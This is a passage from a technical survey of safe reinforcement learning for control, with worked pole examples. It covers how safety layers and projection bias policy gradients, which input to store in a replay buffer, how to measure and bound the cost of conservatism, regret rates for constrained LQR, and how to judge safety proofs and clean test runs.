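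Leaving out M can reverse an update. Suppose the policy is u = −kx with k = 0.1, and the pole spends half its time at x = 0.9 and half at x = 0.5. The layer changes the proposal at 0.9 from −0.09 to −0.18 and leaves the proposal of −0.05 at 0.5 unchanged. Suppose also that a weaker push at 0.9 would reduce the cost by 1 unit per unit of input, and a stronger push at 0.5 would reduce it at the same rate. Without M, the gradient of the cost with respect to k is ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the update lowers k. The layer still applies −0.18 at 0.9, but the push at 0.5 becomes weaker when it should be stronger. With M, the term from 0.9 is zero, so the gradient is −0.25 and the update raises k.

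Gros and colleagues extend the correction to safety layers based on robust MPC. They do not investigate how much the bias reduces performance, but they expect the effect to depend on the problem.

Projection causes a different problem for Q-learning, which learns the total cost Q(x, u) of each input and picks the input with the lowest cost. If that input isn't permitted, projection replaces it with the nearest permitted input, which may not be the permitted input with the lowest cost. For example, suppose that in some state Q = (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − u₁)² and the limit is u₁ ≤ 0. The unconstrained minimum is at (1, 1), and projecting it gives (0, 1), where Q = 2, but Q is only 1 at the permitted input (0, 0). Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the permitted inputs. This also avoids relying on values of Q outside the safe set, where the algorithm has no data.

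### Clipped samples and off-centre exploration

Many RL algorithms explore with a random policy. Suppose that at x = 0.9 the policy draws its proposal from a Gaussian with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Projection moves about 42% of the probability to −0.18 and 16% to −0.3, leaving 42% in between. The two lumps are point masses, so the executed input has no ordinary probability density at the limits. This is a problem because the standard gradient for random policies,

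E[∇_θ log π_θ(u | x) A(x, u)],

requires the density of the input.

Gros and colleagues solve this by evaluating the density at the original proposal and the advantage at the executed input. To prove this is correct, they replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different inputs. The density of the executed input then equals the density of the proposal times a factor that doesn't depend on θ, so the factor drops out of the gradient. The result still holds as the approximation approaches the true projection.

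The gradient estimate depends on which input goes into the density. If the cost rises by g per unit of executed input, raising the mean proposal raises the expected cost by 0.42g per unit, because the executed input changes only for the 42% of samples between the limits. Evaluating the Gaussian density at the proposed input gives this value. Evaluating it at the executed input gives about 0.23g, little more than half the correct value. The error varies from state to state, so a larger step size can't compensate for it.

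The gradient can also vanish. If a deterministic policy proposes −0.05 at this state, it gets no gradient through the layer, even if the best input is −0.25. A random policy with mean −0.05 and the same spread can still learn slowly, because about 9% of its samples land between the limits. If its mean is +0.2, only about one sample in 14,000 lands there.

Clipping also shifts exploration away from the policy's mean. With the mean at −0.2, the average executed input is about −0.222, and the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to about 0.048. This affects deterministic policies too, because their critic estimates the slope of the advantage from inputs scattered around the policy's action. The usual method assumes that this scatter has zero mean and the same spread in every direction and state.

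Gros and Zanon therefore fit the advantage with

Â = wᵀ∇_θπ_θ R(u − π_θ − c),

where w contains the fitted coefficients, c estimates the mean of the exploration e = u − π_θ, and R is a scaled estimate of the inverse of its covariance Σ_e. If σ scales the covariance of the original noise, the two estimates must satisfy

(E[e] − c)/σ → 0 and RΣ_e/σ → I as σ → 0.

The vector c keeps errors in the critic's baseline (its estimate of the cost of following the policy) from distorting the estimated slope. With the mean proposal at −0.2 and c = 0, a baseline error of 0.01 changes the estimated slope by about 0.08. Setting c to the true mean of −0.022 removes this change. The matrix R stops the fit from giving more weight to states where the safety layer leaves more room for exploration. Without R, the pole at 0.9 would get less than a quarter of the weight of a state with unrestricted exploration,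 because its exploration variance is smaller by the same factor.

Under these conditions, the gradient estimate becomes exact as the exploration shrinks to zero. The proof also requires Q to be smooth almost everywhere and the closed loop to respond gradually to small changes in the policy. Reducing the noise is not enough when the policy lies on a limit. With the policy at −0.18, however small the noise is, the mean of the exploration is −0.4 times the noise's standard deviation, so c = 0 never meets the first condition.

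Gros and Zanon smooth the constraints slightly and calculate c and R from derivatives of a single MPC solution, because estimating them by sampling would require solving the MPC problem many times at each step. As the smoothing shrinks, the matrix they must invert can become singular at active constraints. They prove that this does no harm if the learned parameters leave the MPC model and constraints unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't cover a controller that is also learning its uncertainty set.

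### Which input to store

Many RL algorithms save transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. With a safety layer, each transition can be labeled with either the input the policy proposed or the input that was executed.

Suppose the policy proposed −0.05 at x = 0.9 and the layer applied −0.18. If the buffer stores the proposal as the action, the record shows that proposing −0.05 leads to a tilt of 0.90 plus wind. If a new residual then raises w̄ from 0.1 to 0.11, the upper limit on the input at x = 0.9 falls from −0.18 to −0.24. The same proposal now leads to a tilt of 0.84 plus wind, so the record is wrong. A proposal of −0.25 is below both limits, so the layer leaves it unchanged in both cases and its record stays correct.

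A record labelled with the executed input shows that applying −0.18 leads to 0.90 plus wind, which is true under any layer. Such a record is simpler to handle than residuals, which change with the model. But the record does not directly show what −0.05 would have done. If later evidence lowers w̄ to 0.05, the layer permits inputs up to −0.13, and the critic must extrapolate from −0.18 to judge them.

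The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed input, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to inputs the system never received. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed input and trains the critic on the executed one. To estimate future cost, the algorithm draws a new proposal from the current policy and passes it through the filter. This step keeps old records usable after the filter changes, provided that it uses the current filter.

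*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the executed input in a buffer for learning the dynamics and the proposed input in separate buffers for learning the policy. Policy learning needs the proposed input because the algorithm penalises its distance from the executed input. But the method updates its model and filter in each iteration, so any policy data kept from an earlier iteration would reflect the earlier filter.

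Storing both inputs therefore seems the safest choice. After the layer changes, the algorithm can pass each old proposal through the new layer and recalculate the penalty. In the example above, the correction grows from 0.13 to 0.19. This requires one extra optimisation per record, which could be slow with a large buffer and a predictive filter.

### Comparing the remedies

A designer can treat the safety layer as part of the environment or as part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. If the layer is part of the environment, the RL algorithm needs no changes and the critic learns the value of the actions the policy proposes. If it is part of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed actions and the gradient passes through the layer, as in the correction above.

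Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value. For algorithms with stochastic policies and a critic that depends only on the state, even the updates are identical. The versions differ when the policy is deterministic. Both lose information because many proposals result in the same executed input. In the environment version, an accurate critic is flat beyond the limit, since −0.05 and −0.15 have the same result at x = 0.9. An inaccurate critic may still have a slope there, which may by chance lead the policy back. In the policy version, the derivative across the limit is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy.

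In the environment version, designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the squared distance between the proposed and executed inputs. In the policy version, they can add the same squared distance to the policy's training loss. This per-step loss doesn't account for later corrections and falls to zero at the limit, so it can move a proposal from −0.05 to −0.18 but not on to −0.25. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, which predicts the total of all future penalties and so can move the policy further inside the limit.

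The experiments used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles and a building's energy system. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better, and each modified method is shown with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Environment with penalty | Policy | Policy with per-step loss | Policy with penalty critic |
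|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Differentiating through the layer without a remedy did worst on three of the four tasks, where some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment version, but training took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. The per-step loss did best in navigation, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best permitted input is usually on the limit. The small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 in navigation, and because picking the best weight afterwards favours the modified methods.

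Penalizing the policy for the safety layer's corrections does not always improve control, even when it reduces their number. On the quadrotor, a penalty weight of 2 cut corrections from 194 to 46 per run and improved the return. In the building, a weight of 1 cut them from 17 to zero but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. In navigation with A2C, which uses a stochastic policy, a weight of 1 raised corrections from 57 to 100 per run and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. Designers who use a penalty therefore have to tune its weight for each task and should judge the result by the original reward.

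Sometimes no penalty is necessary. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues treated the filter as part of the environment and trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each proposed action prevented every violation, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of the same algorithm without a filter. A filter based only on a learned safety value allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered algorithm. A reliable filter is unusually easy to build for this car because it can always stop safely.

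Two methods from October 2026 learn the safety layer during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) alternates between updating a learned safety critic and updating the policy, and differentiates a correction loss through the filter. Keeping corrections small also helps because the filter uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the correction grows. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the run-time projection with a neural network trained on replayed states. The network initially passes proposals almost unchanged, and training gradually gives more weight to safety. This may suit a simulator, but a machine with a hard constraint needs protection starting at the first step. Even after training, the filter meets its learned safety condition only approximately, because of learning errors.

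### When the policy, the uncertainty set and the layer all change

Oh et al. prove that an RL algorithm keeps its usual convergence guarantee when it trains on the filtered system, and that the best policy in that system performs as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter is perfect and that both the filter and the dynamics stay fixed. A controller that learns its uncertainty set violates the assumption of a fixed filter, because the data that the policy collects can change the set and therefore the filter. The policy then faces a different learning problem.

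The gradient also changes if RL can adjust the uncertainty set. When the layer clips a proposal at x = 0.9, M is zero, but the executed input still depends on w̄. Raising w̄ from 0.1 to 0.11 moves that input by 0.06, so a complete gradient needs an extra term for how the limit changes with w̄. If the objective penalises weaker pushes less, this term drives w̄ down regardless of the actual wind. Only a separate rule, such as Zanon and Gros's requirement that the set contain every recorded residual, stops the algorithm from improving its objective by assuming less wind.

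The problem looks manageable in set-membership identification with correct bounds, where the set of possible parameters can only shrink, so the layer should change less and less. The policy could then converge as if the layer were fixed, although the final layer would depend on which states the policy had visited. In other cases, updating the layer much more slowly than the policy might help. Neither argument is a proof, and none of the convergence results described here covers a policy, an uncertainty set and a safety layer that all keep changing together. The hardest case is an uncertainty set that can both grow and shrink, because a single unexpected gust can then change the limits after the policy has almost converged.

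## Measuring and bounding the cost of conservatism

Safety margins reduce performance. Before trying to shrink a margin, a designer needs to know how large the loss is and what causes it. Some of the loss is unavoidable as long as the safety limit exists, but some may come from guarding against disturbances that never happen.

### Four sources of lost performance

Suppose the task is to hold the pole at its limit, x = 1, and the cost is the squared distance from that target. The wind averages zero and never exceeds 0.1, but the designer assumes it can reach 0.15. The designer initially knows only that the growth factor lies between 1.15 and 1.25.

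The table adds these difficulties one at a time. It shows the highest average tilt that the controller can safely hold, and the squared offset of that average from the target. (The wind's scatter around the average adds a further cost, which the table leaves out.)

| What the controller allows for | Average tilt | Squared offset | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit and no uncertainty | 1 | 0 | – |
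| The limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The limit and wind of up to 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The limit and wind of up to 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| The same, with the growth factor still uncertain | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The constraint itself adds nothing to the cost here because the target is just within reach. Real uncertainty adds 0.01, because against wind of 0.1 the safe set extends to 1 and the planned tilt has to stay 0.1 inside it. Overestimating the wind adds another 0.15, because the safe set then ends at 0.75 and the planned tilt has to stay 0.15 inside it. The remaining 0.17 is the cost of learning, which shrinks as the data narrow the range of growth factors.

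Overestimating the wind sacrifices a lot of tilt because the motor is weak. Up to w̄ = 0.1, the operating tilt is 1 − w̄, so each extra 0.01 of assumed wind lowers it by 0.01. Beyond that, it is 1.5 − 6w̄, so the same error lowers it by 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the shrinking safe set and 0.01 from the wider margin.

A crude set shape has the same effect as an overestimate. Suppose gusts can push the pole 0.15 towards upright but only 0.05 away from it. A controller that uses both limits can hold a planned tilt of 0.95, for a squared offset of 0.0025. A controller that can only represent symmetric intervals must use ±0.15, which again limits it to a tilt of 0.6 and a squared offset of 0.16. Its bound is correct, and the larger offset comes entirely from the interval's shape.

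The four losses also interact. With a target of 1.1, the constraint alone would cause a loss of 0.01, and wind of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.04. The wind adds 0.03, instead of the 0.01 it would add on its own, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the target.

On a real machine, the designer can't fully tell how much of the assumed uncertainty is real and how much is overestimated, because finite data can't confirm a disturbance bound. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the true disturbance set.

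### What reshaping the uncertainty set recovers

In the first of the two Zanon and Gros simulations mentioned earlier, the system has a position and a speed, and its target jumps between −1 and 1, the ends of the permitted range of positions. The disturbances come from a regular octagon, but the controller may use only a four-sided uncertainty set, whose shape RL adjusts.

No four-sided set fits an octagon exactly, so the best choice depends on the task. If the octagon's sides are 1 unit from its centre, a square that shares four of those sides extends 1.41 units along its diagonals, where the octagon extends only 1 unit. For a limit that is most sensitive to gusts in a diagonal direction, the square makes the margin 41% too large. Turning the square by 45 degrees removes that excess but creates the same excess in the directions that fitted before.

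RL learned to make this kind of trade-off. It first fitted the set closely around one corner of the octagon. At step 34, with the target now at +1, the tightened upper limit on position began to restrict the controller. RL then fitted the set to the opposite corner, where gusts raise both position and speed. This eventually relaxed the active limit by about 0.019.

The resulting benefit depends on how much margin remains. If the pole's operating point rose by 0.019 from 0.9, its squared offset would fall by about a third, from 0.01 to 0.0066. The same rise from 0.6 would reduce the squared offset by only 9%.

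The second simulation uses a nonlinear model of an industrial evaporator. The evaporator's cheapest steady state has the product concentration exactly at its lower limit of 25, so any margin costs money. RL adjusted the cost gradient, the uncertainty set and the feedback gain, and these parameters had stopped changing by the end of the run. The uncertainty set grew, but the terminal set moved closer to the cheapest operating point. A larger uncertainty set can therefore be less conservative for a particular task if it grows in a harmless direction and the feedback also improves.

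Zanon and Gros's simulations show that learning can reduce a margin, but they don't measure how much conservatism it removes. Zanon and Gros don't give the closed-loop cost before and after learning in either simulation. They report that adjusting the feedback gain in the first system improved performance, but not by how much. They also don't compare the learned controller with one that uses the true octagon, which would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the four-sided shape. And since the learned set only has to contain the recorded residuals, a limit could have been relaxed partly because the samples had not yet reached some corners of the octagon.

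### When a safety filter costs nothing in the long run

Many designers expect a safety filter to limit how good a policy can become. As mentioned earlier, Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a perfect filter does not. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set:

- whatever the policy proposes, the filter applies a permitted input;
- if the proposed input is already permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged.

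For the pole with w̄ = 0.1, the filter must pass every input that keeps the planned tilt within 0.9. It may replace any other input with any permitted one, even a full push of −0.3.

The filter does not reduce the best performance a safe policy can achieve. Any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best policy in the filtered system performs at least as well as the best safe policy. It can't perform better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy. By the theorem, a policy within ε of the best in the filtered system is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

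The pole example shows why a harsh replacement does no lasting harm. If the filter replaces every forbidden proposal at x = 0.9 with −0.3, the policy can learn to propose −0.18, which passes. The harsh replacement lowers performance until the policy learns this, but the theorem concerns only the end of learning.

The first two of the four losses remain under the theorem. It excludes the third by assuming a perfect filter, which must know exactly which next states are possible. The fourth disappears as learning converges. How well the theorem applies in practice depends on how closely a real filter and learning algorithm meet its assumptions.

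Every episode must start in the largest safe set, and the filter requires that set's boundary. Dynamic programming can compute the set on a grid, but Oh and colleagues note that it doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their test tasks have more than 40 observed variables.

The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time. A machine that wears out violates this condition, as does the changing filter discussed earlier. The rewards must also be bounded.

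The theorem preserves a convergence guarantee only if the algorithm already has one. Convergence proofs for RL mostly cover finite tables or simple approximations, so for large neural networks, practitioners usually expect convergence based on experience, without a proof.

Most filters that engineers can compute for larger systems fail the second condition because they reject some safe inputs. To show how much this can limit a policy, the table gives the highest average tilt at which a policy can hold the pole under the predictive filter and the barrier-function filter from earlier, both with w̄ = 0.1.

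| Filter | Average tilt | Squared offset from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| Predictive, 20-step horizon | 0.88 | 0.014 |
| Predictive, 10-step horizon | 0.78 | 0.047 |
| Predictive, 3-step horizon | 0.48 | 0.267 |
| Barrier function 1 − \|x\|, γ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

All of these filters keep the pole safe, but the one with the three-step horizon makes the offset cost 27 times as high as it needs to be. More training can't recover that loss. The theorem's argument still applies to such a filter, but shows only that the policy can become as good as the best one the filter permits. The gap between that policy and the best safe policy depends on the filter, and the theorem does not bound it.

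### What the experiments with filters measured

The car simulations by Oh and colleagues described earlier used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In Goal, a car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, the car earns more reward for driving faster around a circle inside a wall. The filter that simulates a fallback manoeuvre may reject safe inputs if the fallback policy is poor, and the filter based on a learned safety value can reject safe inputs or accept unsafe ones.

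Oh and colleagues compared the filters with two unfiltered algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). They also used SAC with the filters. In the unfiltered SAC runs, each episode ended at the first violation. CPO limits the expected number of violations. Training lasted 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

In Goal, SAC with the fallback filter matched unfiltered SAC, while CPO was well behind at the end of training and caught up only after much more training. In Circle, filtered SAC learned substantially faster than the other methods and reached a higher return than any of them, including CPO after convergence. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving in Circle often leads an unfiltered car into the wall, so the filter keeps it from collecting unproductive data. In Goal, the shortest route is often clear of obstacles, so the filter has less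 to prevent.

The theorem alone can't explain the result in Circle. An unfiltered policy could in principle take the same actions as the filtered one and earn the same return, so its lower score means that training had not found the best policy. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a filter can help learning, but weaker evidence about conservatism. Nobody knows the best safe return in either task, and the filter could still have lowered the achievable return even if the filtered policy matches a suboptimal unfiltered one.

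Schoellig and colleagues give a simpler demonstration of faster learning in their 2026 tutorial. A deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning) has to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left, pushing it right or doing nothing. A barrier-function filter kept the cart between −1 and 2.4 throughout training, and the filtered agent reached high returns with fewer interactions than the same agent without a filter.

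This is one teaching example, so it doesn't show how often filters speed up learning. The comparison also favors the filtered agent, because designing its barrier function required knowledge of the cart, and part of the improvement may come from that knowledge. But a designer who needs the filter for safety will have this knowledge anyway, and faster learning offsets some of the performance lost to the filter's conservatism.

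### How regret grows with time

Regret is the cost a learning controller accumulates over a whole run in excess of that of a stated benchmark controller that knows the true system. If regret after T steps grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step falls towards zero.

Most precise results concern the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the next state is a linear function of the state and input plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. Without constraints, the best achievable regret (total excess cost) over T steps grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With constraints, several results give regret that grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after a million steps is 1,000 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, or an average of 0.001 and 0.01 per step. At the second rate, reaching an average of 0.001 would take a billion steps. For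 a controller running at 100 steps per second, that is 116 days instead of under three hours.

A rough calculation shows where the two rates come from. Suppose the controller explores for n steps, at a cost of about 1 unit each, and this reduces the error in its model to about 1/√n. Without constraints, small errors hardly matter near the optimum, and the loss per step grows with the square of the error. The total is about

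n + T/n,

which is smallest when n = √T.

An active limit makes errors more expensive. The controller has to hold back by a margin proportional to the error, and the loss per step is then proportional to the error itself. If the pole's best operating point is 0.9 and an error makes it hold back by a further 0.01, its squared offset from x = 1 rises by 0.0021. If the target were 0.5, well inside the limits, missing it by 0.01 would cost only 0.0001. The total is now about

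n + T/√n,

which is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3).

The algorithm by Li and colleagues that moves gradually between safe policies has this T^(2/3) rate. It works for systems with several state variables under robust constraints, which must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. Its benchmark is the best fixed linear controller u = −Kx that always satisfies the constraints. Dean and colleagues had reached the same rate in 2019 with a different method.

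### Reaching √T in one dimension

The rough calculation assumes that the controller can gain information only by giving up some performance. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) shows that enforcing a limit can provide some information without that loss. The paper considers systems with one state and one input, x⁺ = ax + bu + w, where a and b are unknown.

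Suppose the pole's controller always applies u = −0.2x. The data then determine only a − 0.2b, which equals 1 for the true values a = 1.2 and b = 1 but also for a = 1.4 and b = 2. If a safety correction changes the input at x = 1 from −0.2 to −0.3, the true system moves to 0.9 on average, while the alternative would move to 0.8, so the data can now distinguish them. The controller had to make this correction anyway, and it provides as much information as a deliberate experiment would.

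If the noise is wide enough to trigger such corrections often, regret grows only as √T. For other noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the first paper proves a T^(2/3) bound. The second paper in the series, Schiffer and Janson (2025), proves a √T bound for all noise with such tails by treating two cases separately.

In a run of T steps, the algorithm first explores for about √T steps, which gives a model error of about T^(−1/4). If T is a million, it explores for 1,000 steps and the error is about 0.03. The algorithm then estimates whether the limits will matter often.

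If the safety constraints will matter only rarely, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for the estimated model and corrects unsafe inputs. It has to correct at most about a T^(−1/4) fraction of the T inputs, and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the control cost. Over a million steps, about 32,000 corrections that each add about 0.03 increase the total cost by about 1,000, which is √T.

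If the safety limits often change the controller's actions, these corrections keep providing information, and the model error after t steps falls to about 1/√t without further exploration. The loss per step is proportional to this error, so the total loss over T steps is proportional to the sum of 1/√t, which is only about 2√T.

No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because √T is already the lower bound for the unconstrained problem, which is the special case where the limits are too loose to matter.

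The second paper's benchmark, the best truncated linear controller, is also harder to match than a safe linear controller. A truncated controller applies −Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a limit, in which case it steers the expected state exactly to the limit. Suppose the pole had to stay between −0.2 and 1 in wind of up to 0.1. A safe linear controller would need K of at least 0.7 because of the nearer limit, and would push just as hard on the other side, where there is plenty of room. A truncated controller could use K = 0.3 and push harder only near −0.2. This saves effort, which matters if the objective penalizes pushing heavily compared with tilting.

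The guarantee requires the algorithm to know the noise distribution, a range that contains a and b, and a starting controller that stays inside the limits with some room to explore. The theorem assumes no limit on the input, so it does not cover the pole's weak motor. It guarantees, with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows, that the expected next state stays within the limits. If the wind is bounded, this also limits the actual state. For example, if the wind never exceeds 0.1, keeping the pole's expected next tilt within 0.9 keeps the actual tilt within 1. If the wind is instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pole steered to 0.9 exceeds 1 on 16% of steps.

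### Reaching √T in several dimensions

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieve √T regret for any number of state variables by replacing the robust constraint with a chance constraint at each step, which may be violated with probability at most δ. They assume Gaussian noise.

The change makes the problem easier because a chance constraint on a Gaussian state is a limit on its variance. If the pole's tilt has mean zero and must stay below 1 with probability 99%, its standard deviation can be at most 0.43 and its variance at most 0.185. With several state variables, the same reasoning gives a linear constraint on the covariance matrix, which contains the variables' variances and covariances. An optimiser can search over covariance matrices efficiently and then recover a control law from the best one.

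At the start of each phase, the algorithm estimates the dynamics and finds the covariance matrix with the lowest cost that any plausible model would allow. That choice is optimistic and may be unsafe, so the algorithm mixes it with the covariance of a policy known to be safe, using the largest share of the optimistic choice that it can verify as safe. For example, if the optimistic plan for the pole has a variance of 0.18, the safe policy has 0.02, and the controller can verify only 0.16 under the current uncertainty, then the optimistic plan makes up 87.5% of the mixture, and more data raise that share.

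The policy also has to change slowly within a phase. Earlier unconstrained methods only needed the predicted covariance to be accurate in total over the run, but here it must be accurate at every step. A new phase starts only when the controller has gained substantially more information, so there are few large policy changes.

The benchmark is the best stable linear controller that meets the same chance constraints, chosen with knowledge of the true dynamics. Hutchinson and colleagues assume a known bound on the size of the dynamics matrices and a known linear controller that stabilises the system and meets the constraints with some margin. They also assume that noise affects every direction of the state.

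A chance constraint is a much weaker guarantee than a hard constraint. If δ, the allowed probability of violation at each step, is 0.01, a limit could fail on about 10,000 of a million steps. Limits on the input are chance constraints too, since a linear controller responds to unbounded noise with unbounded inputs. A real motor can't exceed its maximum, so it would saturate, and the analysis doesn't cover saturation.

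| Result | System and noise | Constraint | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Several dimensions, bounded | Robust | Best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson (2024) | One dimension, light-tailed | Expected next state | Best controller in a general class | T^(2/3), or √T if the noise is wide |
| Schiffer and Janson (2025) | One dimension, light-tailed | Expected next state | Best truncated linear controller | √T |
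| Hutchinson and colleagues | Several dimensions, Gaussian | Chance constraint at each step | Best linear controller under the same constraints | √T |

None of these results achieves √T in several dimensions under robust constraints. In April 2026, Hutchinson and colleagues described this as an open problem in the earlier literature. They wrote that their techniques don't apply directly to robust constraints, and that it is unclear whether the one-dimensional approach extends to more dimensions. The free information may be harder to obtain in several dimensions, because a correction along one direction may reveal little about the others.

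The rates also omit constants and logarithmic factors that can matter more than the exponent. When T is one million steps, (ln T)² is about 190, so a bound of √T (ln T)² is about 190,000, far above the 10,000 given by a bound of T^(2/3).

A controller can have low regret and still be conservative, because the benchmark itself may be conservative. Suppose the designer assumes wind of 0.15 when the real maximum is 0.1. A benchmark designed for the same assumed wind would also hold the pole at 0.6. A controller that quickly learned to do the same would have almost no regret, but it would lose 0.15 per step for as long as it ran.

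### Bounds for nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, there is no general way to compute how much performance a learning controller loses by staying safe. Hutchinson and colleagues note that most regret guarantees with constraints at every step cover either systems with a finite number of states or tasks that restart after each episode. These guarantees don't apply to a robot that runs continuously.

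Measuring the loss from conservatism requires a comparison with the best safe controller. The pole's best safe operating point can be found with one line of algebra, but for a nonlinear system with many states, finding the best safe controller is at least as hard as computing the largest safe set. A designer can drop the constraints and compute a level of performance that no safe controller can beat, but the gap to that level combines the loss from conservatism with the loss that the constraints make unavoidable. SageDynX, the task-directed exploration method described earlier, comes closer to isolating the loss from conservatism by comparing an optimistic estimate of the achievable reward with a certified one. The gap between these estimates bounds the remaining loss only if the assumed function norm is valid, and it can't be used to check whether the assumed disturbance bound is too large.

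Methods with fewer assumptions provide even less basis for calculating the performance lost to conservatism. In domain randomisation, for example, engineers train a policy in a simulator while varying the physical parameters, so that the policy also works on a real machine whose parameters they don't know exactly. Schoellig and colleagues observe that the resulting loss of performance is difficult to characterise in advance.

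Along with its solution, the optimiser inside a linear MPC controller returns a multiplier for each limit, which estimates the rate at which the cost would fall if that limit were loosened slightly. For the pole held at 0.9 with a target of 1, the multiplier is 0.2, and at 0.6 it is 0.8. Moving the limit from 0.9 to 0.6 should therefore raise the cost by at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and at most 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the true increase of 0.15 lies between them. These bounds hold because the problem is convex. In a nonconvex problem, loosening a limit slightly can open up a different route, such as a gap between two obstacles that was just too narrow before, and the multiplier does not account for this.

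## Testing the controller and judging a safety claim

Someone deciding whether to accept a learned controller, such as a plant manager or a regulator, usually receives a theorem and a record of test runs. The theorem should come first because it can establish that a limit will always hold, which no number of clean runs can do, provided the machine meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Reading the proof

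These checks are in order because a failure at one often makes the later ones pointless.

1. Write down what the theorem guarantees: a hard constraint, a chance constraint or a budget, for each step or for the whole run, and whether it covers the learning phase.
2. Check that the real machine belongs to the theorem's class of systems, including its assumptions about noise.
3. Find the initial states that the theorem covers.
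4. List every constant in the proof and note whether somebody measured it, derived it from physics or simply assumed it.
5. Compare the controller in the theorem with the one that actually ran.
6. Find out what the machine does if the solver fails or runs out of time, or if a residual falls outside the uncertainty set.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that its algorithm, SOOPER, guarantees safety throughout learning. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within a budget. It therefore doesn't support a claim about a hard constraint, and the paper leaves constraints on particular states to future work.

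The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the function norm, and a prior policy that stays within the budget under every plausible model. The implemented version used an ensemble of neural networks, and the theorem assumes that the ensemble's error bands are valid. The method does better on the sixth check, because the prior policy takes over if the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast reaches the budget.

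The sixth check matters more for the controller that Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. It solves a quadratic program with a slack variable, so it always returns an input. They write that the solution keeps the system in its safe set "almost surely", but their theorem guarantees this only with high probability, and only for states where the program has a solution with zero slack. A reviewer would need to know how often the slack was positive.

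### What clean test runs can show

Suppose a controller breaks a limit in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on violations per run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

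*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the same expression to prove that even a sample with no variation needs a positive error margin, because an action that is rarely dangerous can produce the same sample as a harmless one.

If some runs break the limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation. One violation in 1,000 runs raises the upper bound from 0.3% to 0.47%. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) points out that requiring greater confidence raises the bound fairly little. For 1,000 clean runs, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises it from 0.3% to 0.69%.

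The runs must be independent, and their conditions must resemble those in which the machine will work. A thousand runs of 500 steps count as 1,000 tests, not 500,000, because the steps within a run depend on each other. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations when simulated quadrotor policies were run from 1,000 initial states. On its own, this test supports an upper bound of 0.3% on each policy's violation rate for similar starts. Testing several policies from the same 1,000 states doesn't tighten the bound for any of them.

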